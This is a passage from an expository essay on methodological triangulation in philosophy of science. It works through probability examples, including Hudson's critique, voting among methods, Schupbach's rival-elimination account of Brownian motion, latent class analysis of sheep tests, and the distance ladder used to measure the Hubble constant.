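Hudson doubts that agreement between methods has any special value. According to *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, he argues in his 2014 book that several supposed successes of triangulation were not examples of it. In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2026) attacks the reasoning itself, starting with conditional independence, which he thinks is far too easy to achieve.

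Suppose an experiment detects an effect, and a scientist soon repeats the experiment with trivial changes. Hudson argues that if the effect is real, the chance that the second run detects it doesn't depend on the first run's result. The two runs are then conditionally independent, so the scientist could make the effect as probable as it can ever be just by repeating one mediocre experiment. Scientists don't get strong support that easily, so Hudson concludes that something is wrong with the argument from independence.

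The mistake is the claim that the runs are independent. Even assuming there is a pipe under the lawn, the homeowner doesn't know whether his detector works, so a first beep makes a second more likely. Conditional independence also has to hold if the hypothesis is false, and repeated runs are furthest from independent in that case. If there is no pipe and a stuck detector has beeped once, it is certain to beep again. Hudson comes close to this explanation when he says that arguments from conditional independence leave out common causes that have nothing to do with the truth. That is a good reason not to assume conditional independence, but it doesn't show that conditionally independent results are weak evidence.

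Hudson next argues that independent routes can lead to a falsehood. He imagines asking three people in the sixteenth century why they believe the Sun goes round the Earth. One trusts the Church, another has read Copernicus and found his arguments poor, and the third has been convinced by Ptolemy. A critic might say that the Church influenced all three answers. Hudson replies that we could then also dismiss three people today who believe the Earth goes round the Sun, since they too live among people who take their view for granted.

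The modern view is supported by astronomy, and polling people who picked it up from books and professors adds almost nothing, so we should probably give their agreement little weight. The sixteenth-century believers also shared a more basic source of error than the Church, because the Sun looks as if it moves. Hudson acknowledges something like this when he attributes their agreement to a shared way of perceiving the universe.

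Hudson also discusses Wesley Salmon's example of several witnesses to a crime who all report the same licence plate number for a cab. If the plate has six letters or digits, there are over two billion possible numbers, so the witnesses would almost never agree by guessing. But Hudson points out that the driver may have fitted a trick plate with a false number. Every witness would then read the plate correctly but be wrong about the cab's real number.

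This is a fault the witnesses share, and how much it matters depends on how often it occurs. If one cab in 10,000 has a trick plate, and the witnesses have no other error in common, the answer they agree on will be wrong about one time in 10,000. Adding witnesses may not lower that rate, but their agreement is still strong evidence. Kuorikoski and Marchionni claim only that agreement makes an inference more reliable, so Hudson's repeated complaint that it doesn't guarantee the truth is correct but doesn't count against them.

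Hudson recommends *coherence arguments* instead of convergence. These use different methods to discover different properties of a thing. For example, if an object tastes sweet, is white inside and is crunchy, it is probably an apple. Galileo likewise used his telescope to discover the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, which fitted badly with the idea that everything goes round the Earth.

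Such findings are valuable, but Hudson's example still faces the problem of independence. Taste, colour and texture all test the hypothesis that the object is an apple, and they support it only to the extent that they are unlikely to mislead together, as they would if the object were a crisp pear.

### A vote among methods

Heesen, Bright and Zucker answer Hudson differently in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, which compares Du Bois's policy of using several methods with the purist's reliance on one. Their model is based on *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), in which Du Bois estimated the weekly incomes of Black households in Philadelphia. He had four methods: families' own estimates, average earnings in their occupations, estimates of the working time they had lost, and the household's apparent circumstances, including the state of the home and the rent. He distrusted all of them,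 so he based each income estimate on three or more.

*Vindicating methodological triangulation* treats this procedure as an election. Each method votes for one income bracket, and the researcher adopts the bracket with the most votes, breaking ties at random. Suppose there are four brackets and three methods, and each method picks the correct bracket a third of the time and each wrong one two-ninths of the time. A purist is right 33% of the time, and a researcher who counts votes is right 36% of the time. If every method is more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one, and the methods err independently, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of methods grows.

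A purist will object that this assumes too much, because most methods are worthless. Heesen, Bright and Zucker therefore consider the case that suits the purist best, in which one method is always right and the other two guess. A researcher who knows which method is perfect should use it alone. If she doesn't know and picks a method at random, she is right half the time (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4), while the vote is right nine times out of sixteen, because the two guessing methods rarely agree on the same wrong bracket and so rarely outvote the good one. The advantage can be tiny. If the best method is right only a third of the time and the others guess, voting succeeds in 41 cases out of 144 and picking at random in 40.

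This answers the objection that triangulation works only if every method is reliable. The errors must still be independent, though. If the two useless methods always made the same guess, they would outvote the perfect method whenever they were wrong, and the researcher would be right only a quarter of the time. Heesen, Bright and Zucker leave open how much correlation would cancel the benefit of voting. In this example, the benefit disappears if the useless methods make a joint guess in one case out of five and guess separately in the rest. Heesen, Bright and Zucker suggest treating methods that almost always agree as a single method, which is sensible, but a researcher may not notice a dependence that appears in only a fifth of cases.

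### Withholding judgement

Voting does better than purism partly because the researcher sometimes guesses correctly when the vote is tied. Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, thinks she shouldn't guess. He proposes that she adopt the most common answer if there is one, and otherwise withhold judgement. With three methods, she would still accept an answer that two of them agreed on, but would withhold judgement if all three differed.

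His example is a scientist who classifies people's health as good, average or poor using their own reports, their record of chronic illness, and physical measurements such as blood pressure. Again, one of the three methods is perfect, the other two are no better than guessing, and she doesn't know which one is perfect. The table gives the results she can expect in 27 cases.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
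|---|---|---|---|
| Trust one method chosen at random | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Vote, and break ties at random | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| Vote, and withhold judgement on ties | 15 | 6 | 6 |

Breaking ties at random adds two correct answers and four wrong ones. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and no answer scores zero, Trpin's policy gets nine points, compared with seven for breaking ties at random and three for trusting a single method. More generally, at most one of the tied answers can be right, so a random choice between them is wrong at least half the time. Withholding judgement is therefore at least as good as choosing at random if its value is at least halfway from that of a false belief to that of a true one. Its value can be lower when more than two answers tie. In the health example, a third of the way is enough, because a random choice is right in only two of the six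 tied cases.

Trpin is concerned with what to believe, but a doctor who has to treat a patient today may not be able to wait. He suggests that anyone who must act should proceed as if the inconclusive study had not happened. That is reasonable in a single case, but if scientists regularly leave out cases where their methods disagree, the published evidence may become biased. Trpin recognises this danger and mentions techniques for detecting such bias. His rule is also hard to apply to numerical results, since two measurements of a household's income will seldom match to the dollar.

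Disagreement between methods at least shows a researcher that something is wrong. If the two useless measures of health always gave the same answer, the vote would never be tied, so she would always adopt their answer and never withhold judgement. She would be right in only a third of cases, even though one of her three methods was perfect.

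## Should diversity be judged by the rival explanations each method rules out?

Suppose the man with the bathroom scale suspects that the carpet, rather than weight loss, explains the three-kilogram drop. He weighs himself again on a tiled floor with the same scale and battery, so the second weighing shares almost every possible fault with the first. But if the reading is just as low, the carpet can't be the explanation. The second weighing is diverse under explanatory independence because it rules out a rival explanation that the first left open.

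### Ruling out rivals

Schupbach takes the idea from the philosopher Paul Horwich, who proposed in 1982 that diverse evidence tends to eliminate the most plausible competitors of a hypothesis. Horwich compares a diverse body of evidence, D, with a narrow one, N. He assumes that exactly one hypothesis on a list is true, and that the favoured hypothesis, H, makes both D and N certain. The rules of probability then give

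Pr(H | D) / Pr(H | N) = Pr(N) / Pr(D)

H makes both D and N certain, so D supports H more strongly than N does if D was less likely to occur. Any difference in how likely they were can come only from the rivals to H.

For example, the man might give a 50% chance to real weight loss, 40% to the carpet and 10% to a weak battery, each of which would fully account for the low reading. A second low reading on the carpet leaves these chances unchanged. A second low reading on the tiles rules out the carpet, so the probability of weight loss rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. A second low reading on the carpet with a new battery rules out only the weak battery, so the probability rises to 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. Moving to the tiles and changing the battery are both small changes to the method, but moving to the tiles raises the probability more because it rules out a much more plausible rival.

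Schupbach thinks Horwich assumes too much. Scientists can seldom list every explanation, and the hypothesis they favour may make a result likely rather than certain. Rival explanations can also be true together. For example, a man can lose weight and also be standing on a soft floor. Horwich compares two finished bodies of evidence, whereas a researcher usually wants to know what the next method would add. Fitelson complained in 1996 that Horwich had described the effect of diverse evidence without explaining what makes it diverse.

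### Schupbach's conditions

Schupbach calls methods diverse to the extent that we can put their results in an order where each one discriminates between the target hypothesis and some rival still standing. To make "discriminates" exact, he uses a measure of explanatory power that he developed with Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis h to explain a fact e is

ε(e, h) = (Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | ¬e)) / (Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | ¬e))

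It runs from 1, when h makes e certain, through 0, when h is irrelevant to e, to −1, when h makes e impossible. Let E stand for the results of the earlier methods, Rₙ for the same result from a new method, H for the target hypothesis and H′ for a rival. A new method adds support under five conditions:

1. The earlier methods have all given the result, so we know E.
2. H and H′ each have some power to explain E: ε(E, H) > 0 and ε(E, H′) > 0.
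3. H and H′ compete. Either they can't both be true, so that Pr(H & H′) = 0, or H no longer explains E once we accept H′, so that ε(E, H | H′) ≤ 0.
4. Given E, H would strongly explain a match from the new method, and H′ would strongly explain a mismatch: ε(Rₙ, H | E) ≈ 1 and ε(¬Rₙ, H′ | E) ≈ 1.
5. The new method does give the same result, Rₙ.

In the weighing example, E is the first low reading and Rₙ is a low reading on the tiles. Weight loss has a probability of 83% given Rₙ and zero given a normal reading, so its power to explain Rₙ is 1. The carpet has the same power to explain a normal reading. But a weak battery's power to explain Rₙ is also 1, so weighing on tiles doesn't distinguish weight loss from a weak battery.

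If H and H′ can't both be true, the five conditions guarantee that the new result raises the probability of H. Schupbach puts every other explanation into a catch-all hypothesis, C, so nobody has to list them. Write h for Pr(H) × Pr(E | H), h′ for the same product for the rival, and c for the same product for the catch-all. Finally, let c* be Pr(C) × Pr(E & Rₙ | C), which can't be larger than c. Then

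Pr(H | E & Rₙ) / Pr(H | E) ≈ (h + h′ + c) / (h + c*)

The denominator no longer includes h′, so H gains most when the rival ruled out was plausible to begin with and explained the earlier results well. For the man on the tiles, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1), or 1.67, which raises the probability of H from 50% to 83%.

When H and a rival explanation can both be true, ruling out the rival also rules out some of the ways in which H could be true, but it usually still raises confidence in H. Suppose that after the first reading the man thinks there is a 50% chance that the carpet is at fault. He thinks there is a 10% chance that he has lost weight if the carpet is at fault, and a 90% chance if it isn't. His overall confidence that he has lost weight is then 50%, and it rises to at least 90% once he has ruled out the carpet, provided that a low reading on tiles doesn't itself count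 against weight loss.

The fourth condition is strict because it requires the new result to eliminate the rival almost completely. A method that only makes the rival half as likely would fail this condition but could still be worth using. Likelihood ratios account for partial elimination without a separate rule.

### What made the particles move?

Brownian motion is Schupbach's main example. In June 1827 the botanist Robert Brown put particles from *Clarkia pulchella* pollen in water to study their shape, and saw them moving. Brown describes in *A brief account of microscopical observations* how he satisfied himself that neither currents nor evaporation caused the motion. He then found the same motion in pollen from other plants, so the unusual size and shape of the *Clarkia* particles couldn't explain it.

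Next he tried dead plants, including some that had been in a herbarium for at least a century, and their particles moved too. He now thought the motion might be peculiar to pollen, and hoped to use it to identify the male organs of mosses and horsetails. He gave up this plan after accidentally bruising some horsetail seeds, which released many more moving particles. For a time he believed he had found the basic units of living matter. But he then got moving particles from petrified wood, and later from window glass, metals and a fragment of the Sphinx. Finally he burned wood, hair and other materials and dropped the remains in water, and their particles still moved.

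Other writers suggested that the particles attracted and repelled one another, or still attributed the motion to evaporation. In *Remarks on Active Molecules* (1829), Brown describes shaking water containing particles into almond oil, which produced droplets as small as a two-thousandth of an inch across. The droplets would have evaporated in under a minute in air, but they lasted more than an hour in oil, and the particles moved as briskly as ever. Some droplets held a single particle, which had no neighbour to attract or repel it. He also reversed the experiment by putting tiny drops of oil on the surface of a water drop. The oil drops stayed almost still while particles deeper in the water kept moving, so the cause was not at the surface.

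Brown had eliminated many explanations, but he had no target hypothesis for these results to support. He wrote in 1829 that he could not account for the motion.

Physicists later supplied the hypothesis. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, credits Wiener with ruling out convection currents and looking for the cause in the liquid itself. Between 1877 and 1880, Delsaulx and Carbonnelle proposed that collisions with molecules cause Brownian motion. Blows from different sides cancel out on a large surface but not on a very small one, which explains why smaller particles move more.

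In 1888 Louis Georges Gouy ruled out several of the remaining rival explanations. The motion was the same at night in the country as by day near a busy street, so traffic vibrations weren't responsible. It continued after the liquid had had plenty of time to reach an even temperature, and neighbouring particles moved independently, whereas a current would have carried them together. Making the light a thousand times weaker or changing its colour had no effect on the motion.

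In his 1913 book, as Schupbach reports, Perrin concluded that Brownian motion came neither from the particles nor from anything outside the liquid, and so must come from movements within the fluid. Perrin wrote that after Gouy's work no other cause could be imagined. Brown had not thought of that cause in 1829, which is a reason for caution about Perrin's claim.

### Experiments that share most of their faults

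Schupbach objects to failure independence because these experiments were too similar to satisfy it, yet he thinks Perrin was right to cite organic and inorganic particles as distinct support. An experiment fails here if the particles move for some reason other than movement within the fluid. The experiments with pollen in water and powdered glass in water could both fail because of the water, the surroundings or the way Brown suspended the particles. If we learned that one had misled us, we would therefore have a strong reason to distrust the other.

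The table simplifies four of the experiments. Each uses pollen in an open drop of water near a busy street, except for the change named at the top of its column. "Exposed" means the cause on the left could produce the motion, and "immune" means it could not.

| Rival cause | No change | Powdered glass | One particle, drop in oil | Country at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital force in living matter | exposed | immune | exposed | exposed |
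| Evaporation | exposed | exposed | immune | exposed |
| Attraction between particles | exposed | exposed | immune | exposed |
| Traffic vibrations | exposed | exposed | exposed | immune |

Suppose there is no movement within the fluid, and each of the four causes independently has a 10% chance of being real. A real cause moves the particles in every experiment exposed to it. The chance that the pollen moves is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and the chance that the glass moves is 27%. But if the pollen moves, the chance that the glass also moves rises to 79%. The failures are strongly dependent, as Schupbach says, even though the glass rules out a vital force.

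Kuorikoski and Marchionni treat full independence as an ideal that methods approach by degrees. They reply that methods need to be independent only with respect to causes that could plausibly be mistaken for the phenomenon. For example, all experiments depend on oxygen, because scientists need to breathe, but nobody treats this as a shared fault.

Schupbach doubts that less dependent experiments would have helped Perrin more, but in the table, agreement is more valuable when the experiments are less dependent. Pollen and glass share three of the four faults, and both mislead in 27% of cases. Glass and the drop in oil share only one fault, the traffic, and both mislead in 12% of cases. All four experiments mislead together in 4%.

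An experimenter could also put a single grain of glass in a drop under oil, at night, in the country. If the grain moved, he would have ruled out all four causes at once, but if it stayed still, he wouldn't know which change had stopped it. Changing one thing at a time is slower but identifies the cause, a benefit that Kuorikoski and Marchionni acknowledge. They regard this piecemeal elimination as compatible with triangulation, but think Schupbach's pollen example illustrates elimination better than triangulation.

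### What the table leaves out

Every row of the table contains at least one immune experiment, so no single cause on the list can explain all four results. Two causes together still could, since a vital force might move the pollen while evaporation moves the glass. This is unlikely if the causes are unrelated, which is why the risk fell to 4%. But if either all four causes were real or none were, with a 10% chance that all were, all four experiments would mislead in 10% of cases, as often as a single experiment would. Having an immune experiment for every cause is therefore reassuring only if the remaining faults are unlikely to occur together, which is a question about failure independence.

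Two rows can also have the same cause. For the camera and microphone in the garden, a table might list a drained battery and an iced-up microphone separately and show one device immune to each, even though cold causes both. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that seemingly different failure patterns in programs written by language models often come from the same faults.

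The table also doesn't give the probability of each rival. If a vital force had a 60% chance of being real and each of the other causes had a 5% chance, the pollen alone would mislead in 66% of cases. Adding the glass, which removes one rival, would reduce this to 14%, while adding the drop in oil, which removes two, would reduce it only to 62%. In this case, focusing on the most plausible rival, as Schupbach emphasizes, is better than counting differences.

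Unlisted rivals are a harder problem, because ruling out every rival on a list doesn't show that the list is complete. The best a researcher can do is choose methods that differ in many ways, including ways that don't correspond to any fault she has thought of. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give this as a reason to vary as many relevant features as possible. Varying only the features that matter to known rivals gives less protection against an unknown one.

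Some rival explanations remain even when every method works correctly. Suppose all four experiments have correctly detected their stated target, movement within the fluid. Matter might still be continuous, with no molecules. Perrin answered this rival with a separate argument. When someone pours water into a tub, the orderly motion breaks up into smaller and more irregular motions. If this could continue without limit, he reasoned, no lasting motion would be visible under a microscope. Brownian motion never stops, so he concluded that the fluid must consist of separate parts within which motion can't break up further.

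Results can also agree because of how they were selected. Brown first reported that he could not get moving particles from sulphur, resin and wax. A year later he reported success with all three and blamed poor handling for the earlier failures. He was probably right, but an experimenter who retried every failure but no successes could make almost any result look universal, and a table of experiments would not show the selective retrying.

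### Avogadro's number

A shared mistaken assumption would be a row with no immune method, and it could explain why Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number agreed.

Perrin defined the number, N, as the count of molecules in a gram-molecule of a substance, which is the mass that occupies the same volume as 2 grams of hydrogen when both are gases at the same temperature and pressure. One of his methods used tiny, identical grains suspended in a liquid. The grains thin out with height, as air does up a mountain, and the rate at which they do so gives their average energy of motion, W. Perrin assumed that a molecule has the same average energy, which he considered plausible but not certain. With T for the absolute temperature and R for the gas constant, the gas laws then give

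N = 3RT / 2W

In his Nobel lecture, Perrin said that his research was based on the gas laws and on Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules under the same conditions. Suppose his value for the gas constant R had been 10% too high. Every method that calculated Avogadro's number N in proportion to R would have made N 10% too high, and the agreement among these methods would have hidden the mistake. But a mistake about the number of molecules would have given no reason to doubt that they exist. To explain the results without molecules, a critic needs a false assumption that would lead very different procedures to the same number even if there were nothing to count. Such an assumption is much harder to find, though that doesn't prove there isn't one.

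On Schupbach's account, a shared assumption is one more rival to eliminate. A researcher can test the assumption or look for a method that doesn't use it. Perrin tested one such assumption, Stokes's formula, which relates the drag on a small sphere to its size and speed. After critics challenged him, he checked that the formula held for his particles, according to *Brownian Motion*, a historical note in the edition of Einstein's papers.

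The thirteen values are also a case where naming rival explanations is not enough. An error peculiar to one method can't explain why a second method agrees with it. The agreement could still come from shared errors, or from separate errors that happened to produce similar numbers. A third and a fourth method make this coincidence less likely without eliminating any particular cause. The size of the reduction depends on how independently the methods fail. Kuorikoski and Marchionni consider Perrin's full range of experiments a better example of triangulation than the different kinds of pollen.

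### Models with contradictory assumptions

Schupbach intends his account to cover models too. If a predator-prey model still yields the Volterra principle when the prey can hide, then the assumption that they can't hide wasn't responsible for the result. Harris accepts the account for Brownian motion but argues that it fails for many models.

She takes her main example from the philosopher Eric Winsberg. A simulation gives an equilibrium climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) above 2 °C. Clouds are too small for the simulation's grid, so the modellers represent them with simplified equations. Those equations might have produced the result. Winsberg suggests that a second simulation with different cloud equations would count as diverse, because it could rule out this rival explanation.

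Harris replies that the real climate can't by itself explain the output of a simulation, so the target hypothesis must be that sensitivity is above 2 °C and that both simulations are adequate, not just lucky, for finding this out. If a scientist thinks the choice of cloud equations matters, she must hold that at most one of two contradictory versions is adequate, so she must reject the target hypothesis. If she thinks the choice doesn't matter, she expects the simulations to agree in any case, so no rival predicts a difference. Harris adds that a scientist who is unsure must be in one of these two positions without knowing which, so the account doesn't apply to her either.

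That last step is doubtful, because an unsure scientist can take the target from one position and the rival from the other. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that the cloud equations don't matter, in which case the first result has a 70% chance of being right. She gives a 50% chance that the equations produced the result, in which case it has only a 40% chance of being right and different equations would give a figure below 2 °C. Her confidence after one simulation is 55%. If the second simulation agrees with the first, she can rule out the second possibility, and her confidence rises to 70%.

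However, it rises only because she trusts results more when they don't depend on the cloud equations. If she had put both chances at 70%, the agreement would show that the result was stable but give her no more reason to believe it. A modeller who relies on Schupbach's account therefore has to argue that stable results are more often true, which the agreement can't establish.

Harris also discusses an objection by Ryan O'Loughlin, who points out that real climate models differ in many respects at once, so scientists can't use them to isolate one rival at a time. This matters most when models disagree, because if they agree, an assumption that only some of them make can't be solely responsible for their agreement.

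Harris thinks agreement can be valuable even when no explanation of Schupbach's kind is available. In a simplified version of her example, there are five equally likely suspects in a murder, and an investigator knows that exactly one of two people in a room saw it. The witness will name the culprit, and the other person will name one of the five at random. If the first to answer names suspect 1, the probability that he is guilty is 60%. If the second names him too, he must be guilty, because one of the two is the witness. The target hypothesis can't be that both are witnesses, so Schupbach's account doesn't cover the case.

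Agreement among models might help in the same way, by making it more likely that at least one adequate model supports the result. Harris warns that this requires some idea of which models could be adequate and how well the available models sample that set. If every available model misrepresents clouds in a way that matters, none of them is adequate, and checking more of them won't help.

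## How can independent failure be checked when the true answer is unknown?

Knight and Leveson could count coincident failures because they had a well-tested program that gave them the right output for every input. Researchers who triangulate seldom have such a reference, since they would have little need for more methods if they already knew the right answers. Without one, they can count how often their methods agree but can't tell how many of those agreements are wrong.

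On a yes-or-no question, if two methods disagree about a case, exactly one of them has failed. Let d be the rate at which methods A and B disagree, and c the rate at which both fail. Then

Pr(A fails) + Pr(B fails) = d + 2c

Suppose a vet tests sheep for liver fluke, a parasite, with a blood test and a search for the parasite's eggs in dung. The two tests disagree on 10% of the sheep. This could happen if each test is wrong about 5% of the sheep and they are never wrong together, or if each is wrong about 25% and both are wrong about the same 20%.

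### Evidence that doesn't agree

Stegenga has broader doubts about what researchers can do with varied evidence. He points out that it is hard to say what makes techniques distinct, and that scientists often lack a second technique because they tend to invent new ones to study things the old ones couldn't.

His main objection is that results from different methods rarely agree. They may be inconsistent, with one method supporting a claim and another supporting its opposite. They may also be *incongruent*, meaning that they concern such different things that comparing them requires further assumptions, as with an experiment on mice and a doctor's experience with patients. Methods that share no assumptions may be especially hard to compare, so seeking independence can make this problem worse.

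Stegenga's example is influenza. When he wrote in 2009, most clinicians thought the virus spread through close contact, because outbreaks didn't scatter over long distances and nurses seldom caught influenza unless they had given a patient close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air. They cited mathematical models and a case in which one passenger on a grounded aeroplane had infected many others. Health officials had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. British guidance appealed to the "balance of evidence" but didn't explain how such different findings had been weighed.

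Stegenga admits that one example can't show that disagreement is the normal state of science. He adds that histories of science favour successes, which makes agreement look more common than it is. That is plausible, but disagreement at least gives a warning, which is missing when methods agree because of a coincident failure.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni answer general doubts about independence by arguing that scientists investigate errors locally, asking what could mislead these particular methods on this particular question. In the influenza dispute, for example, a nurse who gives close care is within reach of large droplets, but she also breathes the air where any fine particles are most concentrated. She is likely to be infected under either theory, so the clinicians' observation about nurses is weaker evidence than it first seems. Scientists can notice this without a general theory of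 how to combine evidence.

Local reasoning of this kind can identify an error that two methods might share, but it doesn't measure how often the error occurs. Researchers can check the frequency in several ways, each of which requires its own assumption.

### Calibration and negative controls

*Calibration* means trying a method on cases where the answer is known. The vet could run both tests on sheep about to be slaughtered, then look for flukes in their livers. This would give her a count of coincident failures, but only for sheep like the ones she examined.

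Suppose each test misses 2% of heavy infections and 50% of light ones, and that within each group the misses are independent. If the vet's infected sheep all came from farmers who had noticed the illness, the infections were probably heavy, and she would find that only 0.04% of them were missed by both tests. In a flock where half of the infections are light, each test misses 26% of infected sheep and both miss 12.5%, nearly twice the 6.8% that independence predicts. This is Eckhardt and Lee's problem of varying difficulty again. Calibrating on cases with known answers makes it worse, because those answers were often easy to find.

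A *negative control* is a case where the effect is known to be absent, so any positive result is a failure. Suppose researchers test whether influenza vaccine saves older people's lives by comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people in both medical records and a survey. They can run the same comparison for the months before influenza arrives, when the vaccine can't yet have prevented any influenza deaths. If vaccinated people have a lower death rate in those months according to both sources, the sources share a bias, probably because healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated.

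If the control shows no difference, however, the researchers can't rule out a shared bias. Doctors might wrongly attribute some winter deaths to influenza, and that mistake can't show up before winter. A negative control also can't reveal real effects that both methods miss. It works best when anything that might mislead the methods about the real question would mislead them equally about the control, and the researchers have to judge whether that is true.

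### Two traits and two methods

Researchers can use Campbell and Fiske's table of correlations, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, without knowing the true answer for any case. They measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Suppose a mountain rescue team assesses its recruits' courage and generosity by having each recruit rate himself on both traits and an instructor rate him too. The table gives the correlations between the four sets of scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

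| | Courage, self | Generosity, self | Courage, instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity, self | 0.50 | | |
| Courage, instructor | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Generosity, instructor | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two measures of courage correlate at 0.40, as do the two measures of generosity. These correlations seem reasonable taken alone, but Campbell and Fiske also expect two measures of the same trait to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. The self-ratings don't meet this standard, because recruits' ratings of their own courage correlate more strongly with their ratings of their own generosity (0.50) than with the instructor's ratings of their courage (0.40).

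It is more likely that some recruits rate themselves highly on everything than that brave people are really more generous. If brave people were more generous, the instructor's ratings of generosity should also correlate with the recruits' ratings of their own courage, but that correlation is only 0.10. The instructor's ratings show a weaker version of the same problem, perhaps because he gives high marks to recruits he likes.

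A simple model separates these influences. Suppose every score combines the recruit's real trait, an error that the method makes about both traits, and random noise. Let t be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait, m the share that comes from the method's error, and r the correlation between real courage and real generosity. If the two methods' errors are unrelated to each other and to the traits, the correlations are

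same trait, different methods: t

different traits, same method: tr + m

different traits, different methods: tr

The numbers in the table fit t = 0.40 and r = 0.25, with m = 0.40 for the self-ratings and 0.20 for the instructor. Method error therefore contributes as much to the self-ratings as the traits do.

But this calculation assumes that the two methods share no error. Suppose instead that the instructor bases his opinions partly on how recruits talk about themselves, which adds 0.10 to every correlation between the methods. Then the same table fits if courage and generosity are unrelated (r = 0), t is 0.30, and m is 0.50 for the self-ratings and 0.30 for the instructor. In that case, a quarter of the agreement about courage comes from shared error.

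The matrix can reveal an error that one method makes across traits, but the team needs more information to find an error that two methods share. The team could add a trait as a negative control. If they knew that singing ability was unrelated to courage, any correlation between recruits' ratings of their own singing and the instructor's ratings of their courage would have to come from shared error.

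### Two tests and two flocks

*Latent class analysis* is meant to estimate how often tests fail without knowing the truth about any individual case. The analyst assumes that each case belongs to a hidden class, such as infected or uninfected sheep, and looks for failure rates that would explain the observed results. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter proposed a well-known version that uses two tests in two populations. Suppose the vet gets these results from two flocks of 1,000 sheep each.

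| Result | Hill flock | Marsh flock |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 100 | 400 |
| Only the blood test positive | 160 | 160 |
| Only the dung test positive | 160 | 160 |
| Both tests negative | 580 | 280 |

The vet wants to know each test's *sensitivity*, the proportion of infected sheep it detects, and its *specificity*, the proportion of uninfected sheep it clears. With one flock, she has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the infection rate. But her four counts have to add up to 1,000, so they give her only three independent pieces of information.

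A second flock adds three more pieces of information. If both tests are equally accurate in the two flocks, it adds only one unknown, its own infection rate. She now has six pieces of information and six unknowns. If the flocks have different infection rates, and the tests' results are conditionally independent, she can solve the equations. For example, let p be a flock's infection rate, s₁ and s₂ the sensitivities, and q₁ and q₂ the specificities. Then

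Pr(both positive) = p × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂)

The solution is that 10% of the hill flock and 60% of the marsh flock are infected, and that all the sensitivities and specificities are 80%. In the hill flock, this gives 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 10%, which matches the 100 double positives. (The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which both tests are wrong more often than right, which the vet can ignore.)

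The fit is perfect, but it doesn't support conditional independence, because the model has no *degrees of freedom* (pieces of information minus unknowns) left for testing it. Allowing the tests to share errors would add two unknowns, one for infected sheep and one for uninfected sheep. Six equations can't determine eight unknowns, so very different explanations can fit the same counts.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
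|---|---|---|
| Infected sheep in the hill flock | 10% | 5% |
| Infected sheep in the marsh flock | 60% | 80% |
| Sensitivity of each test | 80% | 64% |
| Specificity of each test | 80% | 76% |
| Infected sheep that both tests miss | 4% | 20% |
| Uninfected sheep that test positive on both | 4% | 8% |
| Chance that a double positive in the hill flock is infected | 64% | 24% |

Both columns reproduce all eight counts exactly, but a hill sheep that tests positive twice is probably infected under one and probably healthy under the other.

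Testing a third flock may not reveal shared errors. It brings the total to nine pieces of information, against seven unknowns if errors are independent, but the two spare degrees of freedom only check whether each test's accuracy is the same in every flock. If the shared-error column were true and 40% of the third flock were infected, the independent-error model would still fit perfectly, with an estimated infection rate of 33%. Some data do rule out independent errors, because no rates between 0% and 100% would fit, but the vet can't count on getting such data.

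A third test is more useful because three tests in two flocks give her 14 pieces of information and, if all the errors are independent, only eight unknowns. She can use some of the six extra pieces to look for errors shared by the blood and dung tests, provided she can assume that the third test fails independently of both. Here, though, the quickest solution is to inspect the livers of 20 hill sheep that tested positive twice. About 13 should contain flukes if the tests' errors are independent, and about five if the second column is right.

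### How fast is the universe expanding?

Astronomers can't calibrate their methods on a second universe whose expansion rate they already know. The *Hubble constant*, H₀, is the present rate of expansion. It is the ratio of the speed v at which a distant galaxy recedes from us to its distance D:

H₀ = v / D

Astronomers usually give the Hubble constant in kilometres per second per megaparsec (km/s/Mpc), where a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light-years. They find a galaxy's speed from its *redshift*, the stretching of its light. Its distance is much harder to measure.

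The traditional solution is a *distance ladder*, which Matarese and McCoy explain in *When “Replicability” is More than Just “Reliability”*. Astronomers measure the distances to the nearest stars by geometry, from the shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. They use these distances to calibrate *Cepheids*, stars that brighten and dim with a period that depends on their true brightness. Comparing a Cepheid's true brightness with how bright it looks gives its distance. Astronomers then use Cepheids in nearby galaxies to calibrate type Ia supernovae, exploding stars bright enough to see much farther away.

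An error on a lower rung affects every rung above it. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so if the supernovae were intrinsically about 20% brighter than astronomers think, they would be about 9% farther away. The estimate of H₀ would then fall by nearly 9%, which is about the size of the whole disagreement over its value.

The other main approach starts from the *cosmic microwave background*, light that has been travelling since the universe first became transparent. Before then, sound waves spread through the hot gas. Cosmologists calculate how far the waves could have travelled, a distance called the *sound horizon*, and measure how large it appears in the sky. To work out today's expansion rate from this, they need a model of how the universe has expanded since then. They normally use the standard model, ΛCDM, which includes dark energy of constant density (Λ) and slow-moving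 dark matter (CDM). A recent combination of data from three observatories gives a rate of 67.24 ± 0.35 km/s/Mpc.

### A network of distances

In March 2025, about 40 specialists in rival and complementary methods met in Bern to combine the local measurements into one calculation. They replaced the ladder with a network that allows several methods for each rung. For example, red giant stars can replace Cepheids because they reach a nearly fixed maximum brightness. Clouds of water vapour orbiting a black hole emit strong microwaves, and these *megamasers* give a galaxy's distance by geometry alone.

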